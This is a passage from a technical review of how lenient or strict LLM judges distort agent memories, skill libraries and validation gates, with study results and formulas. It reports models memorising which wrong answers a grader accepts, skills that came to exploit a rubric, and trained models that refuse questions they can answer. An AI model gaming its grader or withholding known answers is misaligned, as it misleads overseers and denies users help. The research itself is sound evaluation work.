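This is good evidence that stored lessons can do more harm than the episodes behind them, but it doesn't show that errors passed from one lesson to the next. To look for this, Wang and colleagues marked a lesson as suspect if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons written from episodes that had used a suspect lesson were more often suspect themselves. However, a lesson needed only three retrievals to qualify, so one task's chance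 outcome could decide whether it was marked. Hard tasks could also make both the old lesson and the new one look bad. The researchers present the pattern as an association, not a causal effect.

In a direct test on 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% without lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with incorrect ones. With incorrect lessons, it completed about one task fewer than with none and about six fewer than with correct ones. The sample is small, but these results hint that much of the harm from a wrong lesson comes from lacking the correct lesson it replaces.

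Lessons approved by a stronger model could still lower success. When GPT-5.5 screened new lessons, success on shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that stored only lessons. But adding the approved lessons to the design that discards its guidance lowered success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

### When the lesson writer is at fault

The benchmarks supplied the outcomes in these tests, so a lenient judge can't explain the losses. The model that writes the lessons can introduce its own errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) isolated these errors by giving that model only good material.

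The experiment used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which a solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory. It then read correct solutions to the same puzzles, one puzzle at a time, and updated a set of written lessons after each. With those lessons, its accuracy fell to about 54%. When it wrote lessons from all the solutions in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

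Some of the fall from 100% may be due to chance, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved, and a model retested on its successes can be expected to fail a few. Ten repeated runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles give a better estimate. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten. The fall of nearly 17 points between the first and tenth passes can't come from choosing easy puzzles, because both figures cover the same ones.

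Zhang and colleagues then changed what the writer could do or see while keeping the episodes and their order the same. The accuracy figures are for GPT-5.4 after 400 steps.

| What the model could do with its lessons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
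| Write none, and use the raw episodes | 76.6% |

Most of the damage seems to come from a model reading its old lessons while writing new ones and carrying over their mistakes. The paper calls rewriting the most damaging step, but forbidding it recovered only 6.8 of the 33.4 points between the worst and best versions, while hiding the earlier lessons recovered another 20.0. The remaining 6.6 points are lost the first time the model turns an episode into a lesson.

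This may explain why ReasoningBank, which never edits a stored lesson, avoids the worst of the decline. Earlier lessons could still influence new ones, because the agent's discussion of them becomes part of the episode that the model summarises.

Newer models don't reliably avoid the problem. The researchers let four of them freely inspect, revise and delete their own memories. After 400 steps, Claude Sonnet 5 was 8 points above its accuracy without memory, GLM 5.2 was level, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each 10 points below. All four had scored higher earlier, but comparing their final scores with their best ones probably overstates the decline, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck.

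A developer can separate the judge's errors from the lesson writer's by running the agent three times on the same tasks. The first run uses raw episodes with true outcomes, the second uses lessons written from those episodes and outcomes, and the third uses lessons written from the same episodes with the judge's labels. Any drop in performance from the first run to the second comes from the lesson writer. Any further drop in the third run comes from the judge, and a better judge would fix only that part.

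### Lessons drawn from a chance result

A wrong label can mislead even a careful lesson writer, because it writes the lesson to explain the label. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested a similar problem, in which the outcome is real but due to chance.

The study used 256 invented workplace tasks, such as exporting sales records. Each task had two tools, one that had succeeded in 80% to 93% of past runs and another in 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent chose one of the tools, and the researcher assigned a success or a temporary failure. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using ReasoningBank's instructions for successes or for failures. A new session of the same model then read the lesson, the tools' full record and the result of the previous run, and chose a tool. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers.

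After the better tool had failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% when given an irrelevant note instead. In both cases they could see the tools' record, which still favoured the better tool. Given the typical gap between the tools, the lesson would lower the success rate of the next run by roughly three percentage points.

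The effect varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after such a lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The lesson raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by about 18 points when the record did not indicate that failures were independent, and by about 4 points when it stated that they were. Without that statement, a recent failure might reasonably suggest a fault in the tool, so not every switch was a clear mistake.

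A lucky success had almost no effect. When the worse tool had happened to work, models given the resulting lesson chose that tool 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for models given an irrelevant note.

Lucky successes were unusually harmless in this setting because every model had access to a record of hundreds of runs showing that the tool was worse. The results therefore don't show that only false failures mislead agents. The billing agent has no such record, so if a judge passes its promise of an automatic credit, nothing in the prompt contradicts the resulting lesson.

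The result for chance failures is also an imperfect guide to false failures. In the study, the writer had a real error message to explain, but when a judge wrongly rejects a good episode, the transcript may contain no error. The harmful choices also depended on a reported failure alongside the lesson. When models read the same lesson after a reported success, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. Nakayashiki did not test the lesson without any report of the previous run, though agents would often see it that way.

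Changing the writer's instructions reduced the problem. Adding a note to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one instruction for both outcomes, with the option to recommend no change, lowered it to 3.1%. These instructions might make the writer slower to notice a tool that has really broken, but the study didn't test this.

### When the score trains the model

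A developer can also use a judge's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. The memory systems in the earlier sections don't work this way, but reinforcement learning shows clearly which of a judge's errors a model generalises. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) did 814 such training runs on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1.

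The models learned to answer a short factual question or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for an answer it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore earns a higher average reward than "I don't know" only if the judge is more likely than not to accept the answer. Each model trained on 750 questions and was then tested on about 750 others.

#### Wrong answers that the judge rewarded

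False passes mostly affected later answers to the same question. On the training questions, each judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained on its scores 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. The researchers confirmed this with an artificial grader that accepted a fixed, arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted about 84% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance. The model had memorised which wrong answers the grader accepted, and this did not help it get wrong answers to new questions accepted.

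Training with a lenient judge still did some general harm, because the model never learned when not to answer. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with a lenient judge, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

A training penalty kept the models close to their original behaviour, and the result may depend on it. Without the penalty, between 22% and 94% of answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell by half in two Llama runs with a lenient judge.

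#### Right answers that the judge rejected

Making a judge stricter is the obvious way to reduce leniency, but it can also reduce sensitivity. Yue and Vance raised the confidence a judge needed to accept an answer until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. Both leniency and sensitivity fell, and the loss of sensitivity was uneven. One judge gave 96% confidence to the answer that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because the threshold was now above 98%.

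Seventeen of the training questions asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama was asked for former-state capitals that had not appeared in training. It replied "I don't know" for 98% of the ones it had known before, but it kept answering questions about present-day capitals.

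To test whether these twelve verdicts caused the refusals, the researchers set them by hand and left every other verdict unchanged. With a strict grader, Llama refused to answer 31% of the new questions about capitals of former states when all twelve answers were accepted, 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all twelve were rejected. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the refusal rate rose from 5% when all twelve were accepted to 90% when all twelve were rejected.

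The reward rule helps explain why four rejections were enough. If the grader also rejected Llama's five wrong answers, it accepted 12 of the 17 answers about former states (71%) in the first case, and 8 of 17 (47%) after four rejections. The second rate is just below the 50% at which "I don't know" becomes the better choice. A model that treats all former states alike would then do best to answer "I don't know" about all of them.

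Llama could still name most of the capitals it had refused to give. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of those questions correctly. The problem also didn't show up in its overall accuracy or refusal rate. Compared with models trained on random rejections that refused equally often, the judges' models refused about as many questions they could answer, but those refusals were concentrated on the kinds of question where their judge tended to reject answers.

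A majority vote of five judges with the same strictness didn't help. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the trained models then refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. Shared errors had also weakened the panels of judges on the fact memories, though those errors were false passes rather than false failures.

#### Rewarding agreement instead of a verdict

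Yue and Vance also tried training without a judge. Before training, they sampled the model's answer to each question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers matched, that answer earned the reward; otherwise only "I don't know" did. On new questions, the trained models scored on average 0.2 points lower on a 100-point scale than those trained with the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher). They refused to answer for only 9% to 11% of the former-state capitals they had known.

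This seems to conflict with the fact-memory experiment, where a model's agreement with itself was a poor check. The difference is probably how much the models knew, since Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly all of the fact-memory questions wrong. Agreement is useful only when a model's consistent answers are mostly right, and they weren't for one of the six model-dataset pairs here. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Qwen's answers were right half the time only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. The threshold of 20 rewarded many wrong answers, and the result was 3.4 points below the result from using the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 closed the gap, but finding that setting requires a sample of questions with known answers.

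### Whether memory would behave like training

These results concern changes to a model's weights, whereas an agent with fixed weights stores verdicts in a separate memory. A false failure would spread through that memory as it did through training only if the system kept rejected episodes, or lessons from them, and retrieved them for new questions of the same kind. Retrieval by similarity would probably find them, since questions about the capitals of former states look much alike. The agent would also have to treat the rejection as a warning about the whole kind of question and have an easy alternative, such as refusing or passing the customer to a human.

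An agent that discards rejected episodes does not meet the first condition. It would lose its good precedents about former states, but nothing in its memory would lead it to refuse. It would answer as it did without memory, and before training, Llama answered those questions well.

False passes are likely to spread further in memory than they did in training. A trained model can't reuse a wrong capital of Austria-Hungary on a question about Yugoslavia, because each question has its own answer. But many agent tasks share a method, as the Prague and Brno queries did, and retrieval carries over a wrong method as readily as a right one. Yue and Vance found that the form of an answer, which doesn't depend on the question, carries over in a similar way. When the grader rewarded long answers, the model gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs.

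A written lesson can carry the error further, to tasks that differ from the original in important ways. In Zhang and colleagues' household-task example, lessons that had lost the conditions under which they applied misled the agent on a related task that needed an extra cleaning step.

### The cost of false failures

The earlier formulas treat a false failure mainly as a missing good precedent. Its cost depends on how many other good precedents exist. Suppose k past episodes of some kind succeeded, and the judge passes each with probability S, independently of the others. The chance that at least one remains available is

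1 − (1 − S)^k.

With S = 0.7 and five successful episodes, the chance that at least one remains is 99.8%, so a judge that rejects nearly a third of good work at random does little harm on common tasks. With only one successful episode, the chance is 70%. If the judge rejects most correct answers on one kind of task, as it did when it accepted one of twelve, S is about 0.08 for that kind, and the chance is only 35% even with five successes. False failures therefore do the most harm on rare tasks and on kinds of task where the judge rejects most correct answers.

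Deletion adds to this problem. Suppose the system removes any memory whose tasks average a judged score of β or less. Even a memory that always leads to success has an expected average of only S, and if the judge is informative, other memories have lower expected averages. If S is below β for one kind of task, the system will tend to delete every memory for that kind of task that the agent uses often enough, good or bad. With a lenient judge, bad entries survive instead, which matters most for libraries of reusable skills.

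False failures are also harder to discover than false passes. A bad episode that the judge passed keeps returning to the agent's prompt, and eventually a customer may complain or a check may fail. A good episode that the judge rejected isn't reused as a precedent, so reuse can't raise its score. If the system discards it, no later audit of the memory can find it. To avoid this, an operator can keep rejected episodes outside the retrieval pool, grouped by kind of task, and have a person check a few from any kind that the judge mostly rejects.

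## Skill libraries: when a lenient judge stops bad skills from being removed

A skill library is a collection of reusable instructions that an agent writes for itself. The billing agent, for example, might write a skill for plan changes that lists which account pages to open and what to tell the customer. Each time the agent uses a skill, the system records whether the task succeeded, and it retires the skill if too many tasks fail. If a lenient judge scores failed tasks as successes, the system doesn't count those failures, and a bad skill can stay in use indefinitely.

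Many skills that agents write for themselves don't help, so a skill library needs a way to remove them. *SoK* (2026) reports results from SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests agents with and without skills. Self-written skills lowered the success rate by 1.3 percentage points on average and helped in only one of five configurations, while skills written by people raised it by about 16 points.

### How Ratchet writes and retires skills

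*Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) builds a skill library for programming problems, using Claude Opus 4.7 in every role. For each problem, a router chooses one skill or none, and the model writes a program with the chosen skill, if any, in its prompt. The program then passes or fails a set of tests. When a program fails on a training problem, the model describes the mistake in a few words. Once at least three failures share a description, the model writes a new skill to prevent that mistake.

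The system scores each skill by what the researchers call its contribution:

c = (successes − failures) / trials.

It retires a skill if c is −0.10 or lower after at least 100 trials. Since c equals twice the pass rate minus 1, this means a pass rate of 45% or less. The library holds at most 50 active skills, and when it is full, a new skill replaces the one with the lowest contribution.

The researchers tested Ratchet on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. They discarded the problems that the model solved in all five trial runs and sampled 100 of the rest, using 60 for learning and 40 for testing. Over 100 rounds, the success rate on the test problems rose from 0.258 to an average of 0.584 in the last ten rounds. When the router never used a skill, the success rate barely changed. Because the rewards came from tests, this is good evidence that a skill library can help when the grader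 is reliable, but it doesn't show that one can help with an LLM judge.

Despite its name, the contribution score doesn't compare success with a skill to success without it. Ratchet would retire a skill that raised success from 26% to 44% on hard problems, yet keep one that lowered it from 90% to 50% on easy ones. This also weakens the paper's theoretical guarantee that success can't fall more than a fixed margin (35 points at the chosen settings) below the level without skills. The proof assumes that c is an unbiased estimate of the difference a skill makes, but the score Ratchet computes doesn't measure that difference, so the guarantee can fail even with perfect tests. In the second example, success would fall by 40 points if the agent used that skill on every task.

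### What the ablations show about retirement

Zhang and colleagues also ran eight ablations, versions of the system with one component changed. They conclude that retirement is essential, but none of the eight switched it off. The closest ablation made retirement harsher by removing any skill with a pass rate of 50% or less after only 20 trials. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an earlier workshop paper on the same system, reports that this left two active skills. Success fell by 0.019 from start to end, whereas it rose by 0.328 in the standard version.

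The researchers take the drop as a sign that the remaining skills did harm. The drop appeared in all three runs but was small, and an agent with almost no skills would probably perform about as well as it did at the start. It is safer to conclude that retiring skills too quickly discards useful ones. By comparison, removing the guidance on how to write skills cut the gain to 0.187.

Another version doubled the cap to 100 skills. It removed 55 skills over the run, compared with 89 in the standard version, but its average gain was almost the same (0.317). The gain varied more, from 0.172 to 0.440 across the three runs.

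At least some of the 89 removals must have come from the cap instead of the retirement rule. The agent made 10,000 attempts in each run, and the router used a skill on 73% of test problems. If it did the same on training problems, about 7,300 attempts used a skill, so at most 73 skills could have reached the 100 trials that retirement requires. The other 16 or more must have been removed because the library was full. An operator who only counts removals could therefore credit the retirement rule with removals that the cap caused.

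### How much leniency it takes to stop retirement

Simple arithmetic shows how a judge can disable retirement. As an illustration, take a rule that retires any skill with a pass rate below t. If a skill truly succeeds with probability p, the judge passes a share

Sp + L(1 − p)

of its tasks, as in the earlier formula with sensitivity S and leniency L. For a skill that always fails, this share equals L. Once L exceeds t, even a useless skill is expected to score above the line, and the rule can fire only by chance.

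A lenient judge can easily keep bad skills in a library when the threshold for removal is low. *SkillMentor* (2026) describes a system that removes skills with a success rate below 5%. In an audit reported in *EvoSpatial* (2026), a judge used to manage a skill library agreed with people on 84% of skill assessments but accepted 9% of unsupported uses of skills. If a judge that accepted 9% of failures supplied the scores for a 5% rule, a skill that always failed would have a recorded success rate of about 9%, so it would usually survive.

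In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied this failure by deliberately changing some of the scores from a deterministic reward, which always gives the same output the same score. This let them isolate the effect of the wrong scores. They tested mainly on report writing and used code generation as a cross-check. Symmetric noise, which flips passes and failures at the same rate, did not stop the agent from retiring bad skills. False passes alone did stop it once their rate crossed a sharp threshold, and more data did not fix this.

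Ratchet's rule shows why the two kinds of error differ. If the judge flips a share f of all verdicts, a skill's expected contribution becomes

(1 − 2f)(2p − 1).

The noise shrinks the score towards zero, but as long as f is below one half, a skill that fails more often than it succeeds still has a negative score. If the judge instead passes a share L of failures and makes no other mistakes, the expected contribution is

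(2p − 1) + 2L(1 − p).

The second term is always positive and is largest for the worst skills. The next table applies both formulas to Ratchet's threshold of −0.10 and gives the highest whole-percent error rate at which the rule would still retire a skill in the long run.

| Skill's true success rate | Highest leniency, with no other errors | Highest rate of symmetric flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 45% |
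| 20% | 31% | 41% |
| 30% | 21% | 37% |
| 40% | 8% | 25% |

So a skill that succeeds 30% of the time avoids removal once the judge passes 22% of its failures. Symmetric noise would have to flip 38% of all verdicts to have the same effect. Symmetric noise is therefore safer, but at a 45% flip rate the rule removes no skills at all. The random label flips in the ReasoningBank test were also symmetric.

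The table may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found that only graders with almost no false passes avoided the problem. Few bad skills fail every time, and very little leniency is enough to keep one that succeeds 40% of the time. The grader in the database experiment passed 76% of wrong queries. With that grader, Ratchet's rule would not have retired even a skill that always failed.

More trials make the estimate of a skill's judged pass rate more precise, but they don't correct the judge's leniency. Suppose a skill is retired when its judged pass rate is at or below 45%. If the judge's leniency is 50%, a useless skill has an 18% chance of being retired by luck after 100 trials and about a 0.1% chance after 1,000. If the leniency is 40%, the same increase in data raises the chance of retirement from 87% to more than 99.9%. More trials therefore help remove useless skills only when the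 judge's leniency is below the retirement threshold.

### Rules that compare runs with and without a skill

A rule could instead compare judged success with the skill to judged success without it. If the judge is equally lenient in both cases, the difference is

(S − L)(p − p₀),

where p₀ is the true success rate without the skill. Leniency no longer adds to the score, but it still shrinks the difference. With the database grader, S − L is 0.14, so a skill that lowers success by 40 points seems to lower it by less than 6. A rule that waits for an apparent loss of 10 points would keep it.

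Under some rules, a lenient judge would cause too many skills to be removed rather than too few. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined a published rule that retires a skill if the measured difference it makes is within 10 points of zero. With the database grader, a skill that adds 30 points would seem to add about 4, so this rule would retire it.

Wang and colleagues show that this rule has a problem even without a lenient judge. The difference between the model's results with and without a skill is near zero whether the model succeeds both times or fails both times. In tests with four models, the rule removed more than half of the skills for which the model failed both times, although those failures might have called for a better skill.

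They propose retiring a skill when the model scores at least 0.8 without it and another model benefits from it on the same task. A lenient judge can inflate this score too. With the database grader, a model that succeeded only 29% of the time would reach 0.8. In the researchers' own tests, Claude Opus 5.5 checked 99 marks near the threshold and found that 9% of the full marks it could assess were unsupported. These unsupported marks raised scores near the threshold by about 0.1.

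### Why quality can hold steady while retirement is off

In *The Blind Curator*, the retirement of bad skills stopped working in both kinds of task, but the agent's output got worse only where the judge's false passes also kept it from writing new skills. In the other kind of task, quality held steady, so the problem did not show up in any overall measure.

Ratchet's design suggests how a skill library can limit the harm from a lenient judge. The router can decline to use a bad skill, and the cap removes the skills with the lowest scores. If the judge is equally lenient toward every skill, the scores stay in the same order, so the cap still removes the worst skills first.

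However, the cap removes a skill only when a new one arrives, and Ratchet writes new skills from failures. Suppose the agent makes a certain mistake 20 times while the system is collecting failures, and the judge has an 80% chance of passing each one. There is a 79% chance that at least three are marked as failures, which is enough to trigger a new skill. If the mistake occurs only five times, the chance is 6%. When too few are marked as failures, the agent doesn't learn to avoid the mistake, and no new skill replaces an old one.

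A judge that is more lenient on some kinds of task than others can also make the cap remove the wrong skill. With the uneven billing judge from the first section, a plan-change skill that succeeds 20% of the time would have a contribution of +0.64, compared with +0.32 for an invoice skill that succeeds 70% of the time. The retirement rule would keep both, but the cap would remove the invoice skill first.

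The warning signs proposed in *Library Drift* would miss much of this. Zhang and colleagues use "library drift" to mean that a growing library makes an agent perform worse than it would without skills. They recommend watching the average contribution, the model's explanations of failures and how often the router uses a skill. The first two depend on the judge. False passes raise the average contribution, and the model never explains a failure that the judge has passed. Router use doesn't depend on the judge directly, but a steady rate doesn't show that the skills are good.

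### Testing the judge with planted faults

Zhang and colleagues recommend a defect-injection audit, which measures a judge's leniency before deployment by giving it work with known faults. For the billing agent, an operator could run it as follows:

1. Collect replies that a person has checked against the account records and the credit rules.
2. Make a copy of each reply and plant one fault in it, such as a wrong amount or a promise of an automatic credit. Confirm that the change really makes the reply wrong.
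3. Mix the originals with the faulty copies and have the judge score them with the same instructions and evidence that it will have in deployment.
4. Count the faulty copies that the judge passes, which gives L, and the originals that it passes, which gives S.
5. Work out the leniency at which the retirement rule stops working, and compare it with L.

Suppose the judge passes 30 of 100 faulty replies, which gives a 95% confidence interval for L of about 22% to 40%. This is below Ratchet's limit of 45% for a skill that always fails, so the rule could still remove such a skill. But the limit for a skill that succeeds 30% of the time is about 21%, and L is probably above that. The operator should therefore choose the highest success rate at which the system must still remove a skill, and use the limit for that rate.

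The audit's result also depends on which faults the operator plants. If most are wrong amounts, which the judge can check against the account record, the audit will underestimate how lenient the judge is on mistakes it shares with the agent, such as the automatic credit. A good result is then only mildly reassuring, though a bad one is still a clear reason not to use the judge. The audit is more informative if it uses real failures that people have found and counts each kind of task separately.

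In a later paper, *Who Grades the Grader?*, the same team (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single judge with a set of small detectors, each for one kind of fault. They fitted the combination to ten reference items and checked it against others not used in the fitting. Skills learned with this metric produced 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same system achieved with true outcomes or the best available rubric.

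The approach still needed outside checks. In the report-writing task, the agent's skills came to exploit the rubric, which a separate judge detected. After the researchers added one detector, a judge that took the task into account preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner. That comparison also relied on an LLM judge, so it's weaker evidence than human evaluation would be.

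### Checking skills before the agent uses them

Another option is to keep bad skills out of the library. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, using Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer. When the agent added every skill it wrote, its success rate peaked in the third round, then fell to only 2 points above its first-round level by the fifth.

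Removing the skills that caused the fall recovered only 17% of the loss. The researchers attribute this to newer skills having already inherited the mistakes, as new lessons did in the earlier puzzle experiment. Whether the damage is irreversible, as they claim, depends on the system's records. If a system logs which skills the agent had read when it wrote each new one, an operator can also find and remove the skills descended from the bad ones. Ratchet can also remove them without a log by restoring an earlier copy of the whole library, but it does so only after success has been at least 10 points below its best level for five rounds in a row. A lenient judge could hide such a fall.

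Shang and colleagues' own system tests every new skill before the agent can use it. Software first checks the format. The agent then attempts 14 held-out tasks with and without the skill, and the skill fails if it lowers the success rate. An LLM also reviews the skill for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. Finally, the system adds skills to the active set one at a time, and only if they improve success alongside those already chosen. This step is meant to catch skills that are harmless alone but conflict with each other.

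With these checks, success rose every round and reached 72%, 10 points above the best result without them, and the library was about a fifth of the size. The improvement is encouraging, but the experiment used only 50 tasks for learning and 25 for testing, so a 10-point difference is at most five tasks in a single run. The trial on 14 tasks is also noisy. A skill that lowered true success from 60% to 50% would still pass it more than a third of the time, assuming the runs were independent.

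A deterministic checker scored these trials, so false passes were not a problem. With an LLM judge, the measured difference would again shrink to S − L times its true size. With the database grader, a skill that lowered success by 20 points would seem to lower it by about 3, which is less than half of one task out of 14. A drop that small would be hard to detect without many more trials. Using a judge to decide directly whether to accept an edited skill raises separate problems.

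### Skills that get worse when no reward is involved

Rewriting can damage skills, just as it damaged the written lessons in the puzzle experiment. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite expert-written skills 30 times in a row. The models received only the skill, a one-sentence topic and an instruction to find problems and improve the text, with no tasks, scores or judge. Each model then used its own rewritten skills on tasks with automatic checks.

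On SkillsBench, the average success rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. On a set of medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7% with the original skills to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models achieved with no skill.

To find out what the rewriting removed, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten skills on every topic without seeing the expert's version. They then split the expert's skills into separate items, such as steps and commands. The rewriting was more likely to remove items that the model had not written on its own. After 30 rewrites, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of the model's own versions survived, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none.

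This loss caused much of the decline. Restoring the missing expert-only items recovered most of the lost success on SkillsBench, about twice as much as restoring the other missing items. Marking the expert-only items in the original skills, without changing the wording of the instructions, raised success by 4.8 points.

The loss may be smaller for skills that an agent wrote itself, since these contain less expert knowledge to lose. But a skill learned from failed tests can contain details that the model wouldn't produce on its own, such as how a particular program handles an empty list, and rewriting could remove them. A developer can check whether rewriting has made a skill worse by keeping the first version and comparing it with the current one on the same tasks, using outcomes that don't come from the judge.

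## Judges that approve changes to an agent: testing whether they can tell right from wrong

Many systems rewrite a skill or prompt that the agent already uses. After each rewrite, they usually run the old and new versions on the same questions and keep the new one only if it scores higher, a step known as a validation gate. A wrong approval can do more harm than one wrong score in memory, because the agent uses the approved version on every later task of that kind.

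Most of these systems take their scores from an answer key or a test. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, ask how an operator can find out, before giving a judge any control, whether it is good enough to replace the key. They start from a simple model of how a judge grades an answer with nothing to compare it to.

### A judge that must solve the question again

Suppose a judge grades answers to multiple-choice questions without an answer key, a rubric or outside evidence. The model assumes that the judge works out its own answer and passes the agent's if the two match. Let c be the share of questions the judge can solve, and k the number of possible answers. The model also assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the agent's, and that when the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the k − 1 wrong answers.

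The judge then passes a right answer whenever it solves the question, so its sensitivity S equals c. It passes a wrong answer only if it fails to solve the question, which has probability 1 − c, and then picks the agent's answer from the k − 1 wrong ones. Its leniency L is therefore (1 − c)/(k − 1).

A standard measure of how well scores separate right from wrong answers is the AUC, short for area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a pass-or-fail judge, the right answer wins outright with probability S(1 − L), and the two tie with probability SL + (1 − S)(1 − L). Adding the first to half of the second gives

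AUC = (1 + S − L)/2.

Substituting the model's values for S and L gives

AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

With four possible answers, a judge that solves 25% of the questions has an AUC of 0.5, so its scores are no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A judge that solves 70% has an AUC of 0.8. If the answers are free text, k is very large and two wrong answers rarely match, so a judge that solves 70% has an AUC of 0.85.

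Models often make the same mistakes, as the panels of judges on the fact memories showed. Let r be the share of the agent's wrong answers that the judge endorses. Then

AUC = (1 + c − r)/2.

With c = 0.7 and r = 0.3, the AUC falls from 0.8 to 0.7. If r rises to 0.7, the judge is no better than chance, although it still solves most of the questions. A judge must therefore solve more than 1/k of the questions to be useful, but that may not be enough.

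The model applies only when checking an answer is as hard as producing it. A judge that can run a query, check the units in a calculation or read the company's credit rules may spot an error in an answer to a problem it couldn't solve. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their claims to questions with a single right answer and judges without a rubric or outside evidence.

### Why comparing across questions flatters a judge

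A judge can have a high AUC without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose an agent attempts two questions 100 times each, and gets the easy one right 90 times and the hard one right 10 times. A judge that ignores the answers, and gives 0.9 to every attempt at the easy question and 0.1 to every attempt at the hard one, has an AUC of 0.90.

If we draw one right and one wrong answer at random, there is an 81% chance that the right one comes from the easy question and the wrong one from the hard question. There is an 18% chance that both come from the same question, in which case their scores tie. AUC counts a tie as half, so it is 0.81 + 0.09, or 0.90, even though the judge never read an answer.

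Chen and colleagues remove this effect by comparing right and wrong answers only within the same question. Any part of the score that depends only on the question then cancels out. In the example, all the comparisons are ties, and the AUC falls to 0.5. The method needs questions that the agent has answered both correctly and incorrectly, so the agent must attempt each question several times.

The within-question figure is the one that matters for a gate, because a gate compares two versions of a skill on the same questions. A judge whose scores reflect only question difficulty would give both versions the same average. Such a judge could still be somewhat useful in a memory store, since successes on easy tasks are more likely to be real, but the store would keep few precedents for hard tasks, where the agent needs them most.

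### Recording the judge's scores without using them

Chen and colleagues measured a judge under realistic conditions by attaching it to SkillOpt, a system that rewrites a skill and keeps the new version if its verified score improves. The judge scored the agent's answers, but its scores did not affect which versions SkillOpt kept. The rewriting therefore went exactly as it would have without the judge, and the researchers could compare each of the judge's scores with the true outcome. They call this a non-intervening probe.

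An early version of the probe gave the judge only the letter of the chosen option, without the text of the options. No judge could grade an answer from that, so the result made the judge look useless. Operators who copy this method should check that the judge receives the whole answer.

The agent in the main test was Claude Haiku, and the judge was Claude Sonnet, a larger model from the same company. The researchers measured how many questions Sonnet could solve by itself, then used the formula to calculate the highest AUC it should reach as a judge.

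| Task | Possible answers | Solved by the judge | AUC across questions | AUC within questions | Highest AUC predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | 5 | 27% | 0.457 | 0.489 | 0.542 |
| Factual questions | unlimited | 57% | 0.855 | 0.735 | 0.783 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 4 | 63% | 0.735 | not measured | 0.751 |

On mathematics, Sonnet solved few more questions than it would have by guessing, and its scores carried no information. On factual questions its scores were useful, but about a third of their apparent advantage over chance came from detecting which questions were hard. The GPQA figure may be inflated in the same way, because the agent attempted each question only once.

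When Haiku judged the factual answers, it was grading its own answers. It solved more of the questions than Sonnet, 63% compared with 57%, but it was the worse judge, so an operator who chose between them by how many questions they solve would pick the wrong one. Haiku's AUC within questions was only 0.634. If the second formula holds, Haiku endorsed about 37% of the agent's wrong answers and Sonnet about 10%. Random noise in Haiku's scores could explain part of the gap, but a model that repeats its own mistakes when grading would produce the same result.

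These results fit the formula, but the test is lenient. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a judge that scored at random would also satisfy it. Only Haiku's value on GPQA exceeded the limit, at 0.794 compared with a predicted 0.694. Chen and colleagues suggest that difficulty inflated this figure, or that reading the agent's reasoning helped Haiku solve questions it couldn't solve alone.

They also show why a published benchmark score is a poor estimate of c. Sonnet was right on 84.0% of the GPQA questions it finished answering. Including the questions on which it ran out of tokens lowers this to 62.6%. It solved 54.7% of similar questions that it was less likely to have seen in training. Using 84.0% for c, the formula would predict an AUC of 0.89, far above the 0.735 observed.

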